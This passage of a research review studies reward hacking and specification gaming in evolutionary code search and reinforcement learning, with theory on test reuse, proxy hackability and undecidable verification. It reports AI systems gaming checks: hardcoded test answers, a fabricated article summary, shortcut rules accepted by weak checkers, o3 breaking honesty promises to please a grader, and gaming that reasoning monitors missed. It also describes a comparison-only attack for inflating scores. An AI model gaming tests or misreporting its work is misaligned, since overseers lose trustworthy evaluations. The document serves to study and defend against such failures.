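Hu and colleagues also built chains in which each agent learned from the one before, so that only the first ever saw the original source. Suppose a small share x of the passing programs are exploits and each agent sees k of them. The chance that one of its examples is an exploit is about kx. If a single such example leads it to produce an exploit with probability θ, and it passes without help with probability u, then the share in the next generation is approximately

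$$x' \approx \frac{k\,\theta}{u}\,x$$

With five examples and θ = 0.1, an agent that passes 40% of the time increases the share of exploits by a quarter at each step. One that passes 80% of the time reduces it by more than a third, because its genuine solutions dilute the exploits. This fits the experiments, in which exploits tended to disappear on the full set of tasks but persisted in several chains on hard ones. In one of those chains, exploits became more common and the code comments justifying them became more persuasive. An evolutionary loop stuck on a difficult problem also has few honest high-scoring examples, though this experiment didn't test one.

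Every model produced fewer exploits when asked to check whether its program really solved the problem. In a different set-up, separate reviewing agents accepted or rejected each program. They blocked most exploits but also rejected some genuine solutions, and most reviewers let more exploits through when they could see that a program had passed the lenient test.

### Telling gaming from overfitting

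These experiments changed different things between the visible test and the hidden one, so a gap can mean different things.

| Study | What the hidden test changed | What a gap can include |
|---|---|---|
| Gallego | The configuration of the same task | Narrow tuning, untested errors, lack of room to improve |
| Yu and colleagues | The tasks, and in one set the type of crash | Assumptions that hold only for the search tasks |
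| Zhao and colleagues | The combination of features | Gaming, but also unfinished software |
| Hu and colleagues | The evaluator, with the same test inputs | Known ways of fooling the lenient evaluator |

No single test design catches every program that cheats. Some of the agents that Hu and colleagues trained wrote the expected answers directly into their programs. The strict evaluator accepted these programs because it used the same inputs. New inputs would have exposed them, but may not expose a program that makes the testing tool report success whatever the answer.

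Some of the code looks deliberately fitted to the visible tests. In SpecBench, one agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was a table of those tests and their answers. In Gallego's experiment, GPT-5.5 explained a branch for one grid size by saying that the benchmark sizes were already known. Other failures show no sign of intent. Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine, which then ran at 2.10 times its original speed in the measured mode but 0.34 times in the hidden mode. The hidden mode used the routine 15 times per thread rather than three, which exhausted the chip's fast storage. In ten rounds of recorded reasoning, the model never mentioned the hidden mode. Gallego's two graders disagreed on whether this kernel was tuned for the measured case or had overfitted the data.

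The distinction affects how people can find the problem. A simple text search for branches that test configuration values flags every kernel in Gallego's experiment that explicitly singled out a configuration, even before any hidden test is run. It would miss the slow multiplication routine and the wrong constant, which Gallego found only by running the kernels on cases that the evolutionary search had never used.

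## Theory: how much a test still proves after a search has optimized against it

In Gallego's experiment on evolved GPU kernels, 30% of the wins failed to carry over to a configuration that the search had not used. An appendix to the same paper works out how far a measured score can exceed the true one in any search of this kind, however the candidates are proposed. That result applies to tests that a search has used too often, but evaluators that measure slightly the wrong thing and programs that are hard to analyze need different mathematics.

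### What a search learns about its tests

Suppose that test cases come at random from some range of conditions, and that a program c earns a payoff on each case. The highest and lowest possible payoffs differ by B. The program's true score J(c) is its average payoff over the whole range of conditions, and its measured score Ĵ(c) is its average over the N cases in the evaluator. If someone chooses c before drawing the cases, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the sample flatters the program by more than r:

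$$P\big(\hat J(c) - J(c) > r\big) \le e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$$

Evolution breaks this condition, because each new program depends on how earlier ones scored on the same cases. But the new program depends on the cases only through that feedback, which Gallego measures in bits. A (1+1) search whose only feedback is whether each child beat its parent receives one bit per round. If a search receives k bits in total, there are at most 2ᵏ sequences of answers after which it could generate a program, and each sequence determines one program. Counting the starting program, the list of programs it might test has at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ entries, and someone could in principle write out that list before drawing the cases. A language model also makes random choices, but the argument holds separately for each possible set of choices.

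Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to every program on the list, and the chance that the sample flatters at least one of them is no more than the sum of the individual chances. Setting this sum, 2ᵏ⁺¹ times the right-hand side above, equal to β and solving for r gives

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

With probability at least 1 − β, no program that the search tries has a measured score more than r above its true score.

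The reasoning comes from adaptive data analysis, which studies how statistical guarantees change when people choose each analysis based on earlier results from the same data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the formal study of the problem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by the same team of Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, proved the general form of the counting step. Suppose an analysis has at most M possible outputs, and the next analysis would mislead with probability at most β after any one output fixed in advance. Then the next analysis misleads with probability at most Mβ after the output that actually occurs. Gallego presents the bound as an instance of such standard arguments, and checked the appendix's proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, assuming two classical inequalities.

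### The bound in numbers

Take a search of ten rounds with one bit of feedback each, three test cases and β = 0.05. Then

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{11\ln 2 + \ln 20}{6}} \approx 1.33\,B$$

Two scores can never differ by more than B, so this bound guarantees nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of the score range would take about 530 cases. The table applies the same formula to other amounts of feedback, still with β = 0.05. The top row uses Hoeffding's inequality alone.

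| Feedback the search receives | Bits, k | Cases needed for r = 0.1B |
|---|---|---|
| None, because someone chose the program in advance | 0 | about 150 |
| 10 rounds, one bit each | 10 | about 530 |
| 100 rounds, one bit each | 100 | about 3,650 |
| 1,000 rounds, one bit each | 1,000 | about 35,000 |
| 10 rounds, three 64-bit speeds each | 1,920 | about 67,000 |

Each extra bit requires about 35 more cases at this precision, and halving r requires four times as many. The last row describes the feedback in Gallego's experiment, which had three cases per task. For that row, the formula gives r ≈ 14.9B.

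With r this large, the measured score comes with no guarantee. That doesn't mean the programs are bad, and most of the wins did transfer. The formula counts every bit the feedback could carry, but a search probably can't exploit most digits of a measured speed.

Even a small r would leave several gaps. The proof requires randomly drawn cases, whereas the experiment used a fixed, hand-picked set. It also requires that the search get information about the cases only through the feedback, and this condition fails if the cases were in a language model's training data. The true score is an average, so a rare but disastrous failure can barely change it. Both scores also come from the same evaluator, so they would agree perfectly about the sorting program that returned an empty list, even though it was useless.

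### An attack that uses only comparisons

No proof could make r much smaller for every search, because Gallego also constructs a search that inflates its score at nearly the maximum rate. The construction assumes that the test cases fall into m equally common groups and that a program can recognise a case's group. It also assumes that one can write programs that score σ above some baseline on chosen groups and σ below it on others.

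A test might have 48 cases drawn at random from 12 groups. Each group supplies four cases on average, but a random draw is uneven, so group 1 might have six cases and group 2 only three. The search submits a program that does better than the baseline on group 1 and worse on group 2. The only feedback is whether this program beat the baseline, and that shows which group has more cases. If the 12 groups are split into six pairs, six such comparisons are enough to build a program that does well on the larger group in every pair and badly on the smaller one.

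This program's true score equals the baseline, since all groups are equally common in the long run and the gains cancel the losses. Its measured score is higher by an average of at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}$$

provided m is no more than a quarter of N. If σ is half the score range, the example guarantees an average inflation of about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Gallego's simulations gave about 14. For comparison, the upper bound for six bits and 48 cases is about 29 points. Both bounds grow with the square root of k/N, so only the constants leave room for improvement.

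A program can easily meet the assumption about recognising cases, as the kernel with a special path for d = 2 did by reading its settings. With three fixed configurations, a program can recognise each one exactly, and only the score range limits how much it can inflate its score. But the attack is a deliberate strategy, and an ordinary search may not find anything close to it.

### Cases that a program cannot guess

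Writing a branch for a particular case pays off only if that case turns up. Suppose a program can single out at most L cases by name, treats all the rest alike, and no case has a probability above μ. Gallego proves that the expected inflation is then at most

$$2\sigma L\sqrt{\mu/N}$$

A transform used in post-quantum encryption provides an example. If the test varies the modulus (the number at which the arithmetic wraps around), a handful of branches covers the few standard values, such as 3,329 and 8,380,417. If the test instead draws the size of the problem from about 100,000 possibilities, μ is roughly 0.00001. With 2,048 cases and 128 named sizes, the inflation is at most 0.018σ. In simulation, the comparison attack on 128 recognisable groups achieved about 0.14σ, eight times as much.

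Unguessable values protect a test only against programs that name individual cases. A program can also treat sizes below the median one way and sizes above it another, without guessing any particular size. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely cases, an attack based on such ranges inflated the score more than 40 times as much as one that named individual cases. The kernel that assumed an even spread of points across buckets had likewise adapted to a general feature of the data. Unguessable values cannot prevent this kind of adaptation, so Gallego also recommends running the final program on kinds of data that the search could not anticipate.

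### A held-out set that a search can reuse

Using a held-out test only once, after the search ends, keeps the results from influencing that search, but the team then needs new cases for its next one. Dwork and colleagues devised Thresholdout, which lets people consult the same held-out set many times, alongside a training set that the search may examine freely.

For each program, Thresholdout compares the average scores on the training and held-out sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 with some random noise added, it returns the training average, which the search could have calculated already. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average, again with noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. The search therefore gets very little information about the held-out cases except when it has overfitted, and the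 noise hides the influence of any single case.

The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer accurately grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as the number of overfitted programs grows no faster than the square of the number of cases. An evolutionary search that keeps proposing overfitted programs will reach that limit quickly. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs, based on cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more questions than about the square of the number of cases for an adversary who knows the underlying distribution.

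Their second method, SparseValidate, uses the fact that a long series of mostly identical answers carries little information. Suppose a search submits 100 candidates to a yes-or-no test and must stop after the seventh acceptance. The search then has about 2³⁴ possible histories instead of 2¹⁰⁰. By the same counting argument as before, about 1,300 cases are enough to certify the final program to within a tenth of the score range, compared with about 3,600 without the limit on acceptances. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* notes that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt used a similar analysis to keep the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions accurate.

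### When a higher score can never mean a worse result

With enough fresh cases, a team can be confident that a measured score is close to the true average of that score. The score may still be a poor stand-in for what the team wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when it is safe to optimize such a stand-in, or proxy. They consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Let J₁ be a policy's expected true reward and J₂ its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

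$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. The definition depends on which policies are available, not on how a search moves among them, so it applies to evolution as well as reinforcement learning.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a set of rooms with a higher proxy reward is never worth less to the owner than a set with a lower one.

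That safety disappears if the robot may act at random. A policy that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A policy that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten scores only 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. The policy can therefore be pictured as a point in space, and each reward increases most steeply in some direction. Let r₁ and r₂ be those directions for the true reward and the proxy, as arrows of length 1. If they differ, consider a small step in the direction d = r₂ − r₁. Then

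$$r_2\cdot d = 1 - r_1\cdot r_2 > 0, \qquad r_1\cdot d = r_1\cdot r_2 - 1 < 0$$

If the available policies include every small variation around some policy, a small change to that policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is the same for every policy. Only those pairs of rewards are unhackable. Considering only policies that score nearly the best possible, or only almost deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still include small variations in every direction.

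Skalse and colleagues prove a more favorable result for finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic policies in this setting. Every true reward then has at least one useful proxy that differs from it and is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to exclude the special case where all the policies lie on a single line in that space. But the theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists. To check that a particular fitness function is one, a designer would have to compare its ranking of policies with the true reward's ranking, and usually nobody can write down the true reward.

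These conditions are so strict that failing them is weak evidence of how a given search will turn out. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A pair counts as hackable even if the only disagreement involves a policy that no search would find. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect proxies for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests, as Krakovna and colleagues do, that the risk rises with the strength of the search.

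*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) gives a later definition that is closer to what practitioners worry about. It assumes a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In an evolutionary search, the obvious reference is the starting program. A team can test for this failure if it has an independent way to judge both the starting program and the one the search produced.

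A similar problem arises when the reward is right but the simulator is wrong, as it was for the aircraft-braking controllers. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulator exploitable if one policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. Exploitability is again essentially unavoidable when policies can vary continuously, and a finite list of policies no longer guarantees that a safe alternative exists. However, the paper derives a time horizon within which a weaker form of safety holds, so a slightly wrong simulator is easier to trust for short tasks than for long ones.

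A fitness function should therefore rarely also serve as the final specification for verification. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

### Rice's theorem

A proof that covers every case would not depend on how often the search had used the tests. Rice's theorem (1953) limits how far anyone can automate such proofs. It applies to any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind. Sorting every list correctly is one example. The theorem doesn't apply to whether a program contains fewer than 100 instructions, because that depends on the program's text, and a checker can count them.

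The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can decide, for every program M and input i, whether M eventually stops when given i. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program sorts correctly. For any M and i, someone could write a new program that receives a list, runs M on i, and sorts the list only when that run ends. The new program sorts every list if M stops, but never returns anything if M runs forever. Checking whether it sorts correctly would therefore determine whether M stops. Since no procedure can do that for every M and i, no such checker can exist. The same construction works for a prohibition, such as never issuing a delete command, with the forbidden command in place of the sorting.

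Rice's theorem applies equally to programs written by people and to those produced by reinforcement learning or evolution. All three methods can produce some programs that a given checker can verify and others that it can't. The difficulty depends on the range of programs the checker has to cover. If a search may return any program in a general-purpose language, its checker faces the same undecidable problem as a checker for human-written code in that language. If the search may return only finite-state plans, like those of the planetary rovers, a checker can examine every state. The theorem is therefore no evidence that evolution makes verification harder than other methods do, but it is a good reason to choose carefully what kind of object to evolve.

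Limiting the time period also helps. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves that no procedure can certify the unlimited future of every deterministic system in a broad class, but notes that simulation can check any fixed number of steps. Neural networks of fixed size can also be checked in principle, though this often takes a great deal of computation. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists the difficulty of many such checks for a common type of network. Deciding whether any permitted input leads to a given set of outputs is NP-complete, which means every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

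A checker can also be useful and still be right whenever it approves a program, as long as it can sometimes answer "don't know". It will then reject some safe programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states this limit in its title for systems that screen AI agents. The limit is less of a problem for evolutionary search than for most methods, because the search produces many candidates and can discard those the checker doesn't approve.

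### Undecidability and AI alignment

Several recent papers apply these results to the question of whether an AI system will behave as people intend. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that we already have a function that judges whether any output is acceptable. Even then, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every AI system whether all its outputs will be acceptable.

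They conclude that designers should build systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary finished system. A standard neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and always stops. If its input is L bits long, a checker could try all 2ᴸ inputs, but this is infeasible for large L. It takes less computation to run the judging function on each output during use and replace any unacceptable output with a harmless default. This works for any system that always stops, including an evolved one, but someone still has to write the judging function.

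Agents can lose this guarantee because they run a model in a loop that might never end, even though each call to the model does. A judge that checks only individual outputs also doesn't assess the agent's behaviour as a whole. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this solves less than it appears to. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible, but in the worst case it takes an impractical amount of computation. No general procedure can decide whether a given property holds for every possible finite system, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for systems that rewrite themselves, no general procedure can tell from the current program whether the next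 rewrite will preserve its safety. The paper concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can receive lasting certification.

That conclusion is broader than the theorem behind it. The proof assumes a method of rewriting that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The theorem does not cover a method that provably never does this, even if the method changes the system's behaviour indefinitely. For example, an agent could rewrite its planning code every day while a fixed filter that it cannot alter blocked forbidden actions. The result about all finite systems also covers far more than most users need, since they usually want assurance about one agent on known hardware.

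Großmann's review of this literature, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), cites two further results. Agarwal found that verifying an alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. Alfonseca and colleagues found that no algorithm can always decide, while a sufficiently powerful system is running, whether its next action will cause harm. Großmann acknowledges that such theorems describe the worst case and leave open whether restricted systems can be verified, but argues that a general guarantee must cover the worst case. That standard is less clearly right for a team that has evolved one program and needs a proof about that program alone.

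The main counter-proposal Großmann discusses is Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to produce quantitative guarantees. These guarantees hold only as far as the specification and the world model are right, and Großmann considers an accurate world model a strong assumption in open and changing environments.

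## Comparisons: does evolution game its objective more than reinforcement learning?

The theorems about proxies and program checking apply to evolution and reinforcement learning alike, so they can't show which method games its objective more, but experiments can if both methods optimize the same score. Most such experiments on language models compare evolution with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt from the model, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and adjusts the model's parameters to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

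### Training a model to be brief

Qiu and colleagues, who used an evolution strategy to tune billions of parameters, also compared it with GRPO on a task with an obvious loophole. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, to give short answers. If y is the model's answer and s is a short correct answer, the reward was

$$R = -\,\lvert \mathrm{len}(y) - \mathrm{len}(s) \rvert$$

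where len is the length of the text. The best possible reward is zero, which the model earns when the two lengths match. The formula ignores content, so if the correct answer is "Paris", any five characters earn full marks.

GRPO often includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model's behaviour. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

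where π(y) is the probability that the tuned model gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the original model does. Training then aims for a high value of R − βD, and the experimenter chooses β. The evolution strategy had no such penalty and received no information about divergence.

Each setting had four runs of 1,000 rounds. When β was 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced models that answered in short strings of nonsense symbols. The table gives average rescaled rewards, where higher is better.

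| Method | Setting | Reward | Divergence | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| Evolution strategy | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| Evolution strategy | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

The averages in the top two rows leave out the models that gamed the reward, which makes GRPO look better than it was. Even so, the evolution strategy reached the highest reward in the table, with about half the divergence of the best GRPO setting. Its results also varied much less from run to run.

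This is good evidence that evolution does not always game a flawed reward more than reinforcement learning does, but weaker evidence that evolution games less in general. Eight runs without gaming are consistent with a true gaming rate of up to about 31%, at 95% confidence. The task was very simple, and the team that ran the comparison had developed the evolutionary method.

A modest penalty also stopped GRPO from gaming, but Qiu and colleagues argue that the right β probably differs from problem to problem and takes extensive search to find. A penalty can also lower accuracy. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 because it kept the model close to the original, which was worse than the model training would otherwise have produced.

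### Why an isolated exploit might score poorly

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the two methods add randomness in different places. GRPO picks each token partly at random, so every token is another chance to produce a symbol that scores well. Their evolution strategy randomly changes the model's parameters, and each altered copy then always writes its most likely next token. A nonsense symbol can therefore be rewarded only if it is some copy's most likely next token.

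Their other explanation relies on the fact that an evolution strategy raises the average score of a neighbourhood of parameter settings. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest setting and all its altered copies score 0.9. An exploit scores 1, but only a share q of its altered copies keep the trick, and the rest score 0.2. The exploit's average is then 0.2 + 0.8q, which beats 0.9 only if q is above 0.875. An algorithm that scores only the exact setting would select the exploit, whereas an evolution strategy would select it only if more than seven in eight of its altered copies kept the trick.

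This protection fails when small changes leave an exploit intact, because q is then close to 1 and averaging does almost nothing to discourage it. Many of the exploits in earlier case reports look sturdy. For example, a tall rigid creature falls over whatever its joints do, so nearby designs fall too. Averaging also did not stop a simple evolution strategy from finding the endless supply of points in Q*bert. Averaging therefore filters out only fragile exploits, and nobody knows what share of exploits in a large language model are fragile.

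The argument also doesn't extend to most systems that evolve code. A (1+1) search, GenProg and AlphaEvolve score each program exactly as written, so an exploit needs to work in only one program to be selected.

Qiu and colleagues say that their account of the smoothing effect still lacks direct evidence. One test would be to take a GRPO model that answers in symbols, add noise to its parameters at the scale the evolution strategy uses, and count how many of the altered copies still answer in symbols.

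### Evolving the prompt instead of the parameters

An evolutionary search can also change a model's instructions without changing the model itself. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared this approach with reinforcement learning on simulated rule systems. They based 32 of these systems on real regulations with loopholes that the authorities later closed. One system covered the "Texas two-step", in which a company moves its legal liabilities into a new firm that then files for bankruptcy. They removed the later fix and checked whether optimization would rediscover the loophole.

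The model received the rules and the scoring method, but no instruction to look for loopholes. A separate language model simulated the results of each plan and scored them. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it and continued the search. Every method had the same number of attempts.

| Method | Known loopholes found | Share of proposed strategies that matched one |
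|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 91% |
| Evolution of prompts | 53% | 79% |
| One large batch of answers from the unchanged model | 54% | 84% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of rules | 43% | 79% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes, but the third row matters more for judging evolution, because evolving the prompts found no more loopholes than asking the unchanged model many times. The unchanged model could already find most of the known loopholes, and selection added little. The first strategy discovered matched a known loophole about equally often under evolution (43%) and reinforcement learning (44%). Reinforcement learning pulled ahead as the search continued. However, the experiment measures how well each method finds loopholes under pressure, and it can't show how often either would exploit one when an honest strategy scored just as well.

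Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, looked at whether people can detect the gaming afterwards. They used GEPA, an evolutionary method that keeps a pool of system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each request. A second language model reads one prompt's results and rewrites the prompt. The new version joins the pool if it earns more reward than the original on the same batch of tasks. For comparison, they trained the same model with reinforcement learning on the same flawed rewards.

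One of their three tasks simulated users who ask whether a delusional idea is true. The reward favoured sensible answers to users sceptical of AI, but agreement with users who trusted it. Both methods learned to game such rewards. The strategy often appeared in plain language in the evolved prompts. It appeared less consistently in the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning, so an automated monitor that read this reasoning missed more of the gaming. Using a language model to delete the gaming instructions from the evolved prompts reduced gaming and raised the true reward.

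Two design choices limit the comparison. Biddulph and Carroll picked exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, which puts a monitor of reasoning at a disadvantage. In most runs they also told the prompt-writing model to look for exploits, so the experiment provides little evidence about which method games its objective more readily. It does show that evolution need not produce something opaque, because a person can read and edit an evolved prompt, which is impossible with billions of slightly altered parameters.

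### How much else an evolution strategy changes

Qiu and colleagues argue that because evolution strategies are less prone to gaming the reward, models tuned with them are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. They did not test this claim. Three later studies measured what else changes when an evolution strategy tunes a language model, and they disagree about how much damage the tuning does.

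*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that trained a small model on Countdown, a number puzzle, using either evolution or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. It also tracked the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. That score stayed stable under GRPO, but under evolution it fell to about 10% below its earlier best and kept falling after progress on the puzzle had almost stopped. After 500 rounds, the evolved model's parameters had moved about 1,000 times as far from the original as those of the GRPO model.

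*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compares evolution with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by using each to train a four-billion-parameter model on four tasks in sequence. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the evolved model lost 3.7 percentage points while the GRPO model gained 0.8. On a test of following instructions, the evolved model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

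Behaviour on unrelated tasks also shifted more under evolution. For example, after training on mathematics, the evolved model's answers to chemistry questions diverged by 0.62, compared with 0.01 for the GRPO model. After the first task, the evolved model had diverged slightly less on that task than the GRPO model, much as Qiu and colleagues had found. Hoy and colleagues conclude that this advantage is not universal.

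They explain the large movement as a random walk. A model has a vast number of parameters, and most directions in which they can change have hardly any effect on the score. Along those directions the rewards are unrelated to the noise, so the weighted average of the noise doesn't cancel completely and leaves a small random step. With N altered copies per round and a step size of α, the expected square of that step is α²/N for each parameter. Independent steps add up, so after T rounds with d parameters

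$$\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\, d\, T}{N}$$

The experiment used α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 rounds per task. With four billion parameters, the formula gives a distance of about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. Nearly all the movement is therefore what pure noise would produce, and only a tiny part of it improved the model's answers.

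In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute that this drift must cause forgetting. Their evolved models drifted 41 to 44 times as far as their GRPO-trained models but mostly kept their abilities on tasks they weren't trained on. The researchers could also reset most of the changed parameters to their original values, starting with the smallest changes, before performance on the trained task fell noticeably. They attribute Abdi and colleagues' earlier result to overfitting, since that study used a small training set, one model, one training task and one test of older abilities.

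Overfitting may also explain part of the loss that Hoy and colleagues measured, because they too trained on only 200 examples per task. But Ba and colleagues' results depend on the measure. Evolution's advantage is clearest when they count whether at least one of 32 attempts is right. On a single attempt, across five tasks it had not trained on, their largest model lost about half a point on average after evolution and gained nearly a point after GRPO. Both changes are small, and they support the claim that forgetting is avoidable more than the claim that evolution preserves abilities well.

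A model tuned by an evolution strategy can do well on the new task even though almost every parameter has changed and its answers on unrelated subjects have shifted. Good results there are therefore no reason to assume that the results of a safety test run before tuning still hold. Large parameter changes don't show that those results are wrong, either, since most of the changes may have no visible effect. The team has to rerun the test, which should include subjects unrelated to the tuning. The three follow-up studies measured knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, but not whether a model still refuses dangerous requests, so the suggestion about guardrails remains untested.

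### Gaming after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may preserve more of a model's older abilities, but there is substantial evidence that it makes gaming more common. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model has to summarise articles, but one article's file is empty. The checking code tests only whether every summary is present and correctly formatted. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that code and then invented a summary of the missing article.

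All the leading models the researchers tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training had used coding problems.

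Part of the increase reflects greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to game anything. In the pair with the smallest increase, the earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reinforcement-trained models, so it was not a clean baseline. The earlier models also gamed sometimes, so reinforcement learning amplified the behaviour but was not its only source.

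Besides particular exploits, a model may also learn a general tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards, even against its developers' wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models have this tendency. Ordinary tests can't detect it as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model seeking reward then behaves the same way as one following its developers' wishes.

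The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capability training run with no safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

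| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

During training, the difference due to beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and the tendency to side with the grader also rose on a set of 14 coding evaluations. When the documents set users against developers and didn't mention the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. A separate model trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

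This is worse for verification than a fixed exploit. A model may behave honestly in a test because it believes the grader rewards honesty, so the result is weak evidence of what it would do if it came to believe otherwise. The study covers only reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether an evolution strategy would produce the same tendency. An evolved kernel or bit string has no beliefs about graders, but a language model tuned by evolution could act on such beliefs as o3 did.

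### Changing only the evaluator

A logic experiment separates the effect of the evaluator from that of the algorithm. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the difference. A proper rule might be that a train heads east if it has a red car. A model can also cheat by listing the answer for each train (train 0 heads east, train 1 does not), and a checker that only tests whether each train gets the right direction accepts both kinds of answer.

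To tell genuine rules from shortcuts, the researchers renamed every train and car and left the colours and other attributes alone. A genuine rule still works after the renaming, while a list that mentions train 0 fails. Models trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, including GPT-5, produced shortcuts, and models without that training produced none. The number of shortcuts rose from 40 in the easier half of the levels to 458 in the harder half. GPT-5-mini also took more shortcuts when it was allowed more reasoning, from none at the low setting to 84 at the high one.

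Those models differ in many ways besides their training, so Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two identical models with the same reinforcement learning method, but rewarded one using the weak checker, which compares labels, and the other using the strict checker, which renames the objects. The gap between the first model's scores under the two checkers grew steadily, while the second model's gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle and one kind of shortcut, but in that setting the choice of checker determined whether the model learned to cheat.

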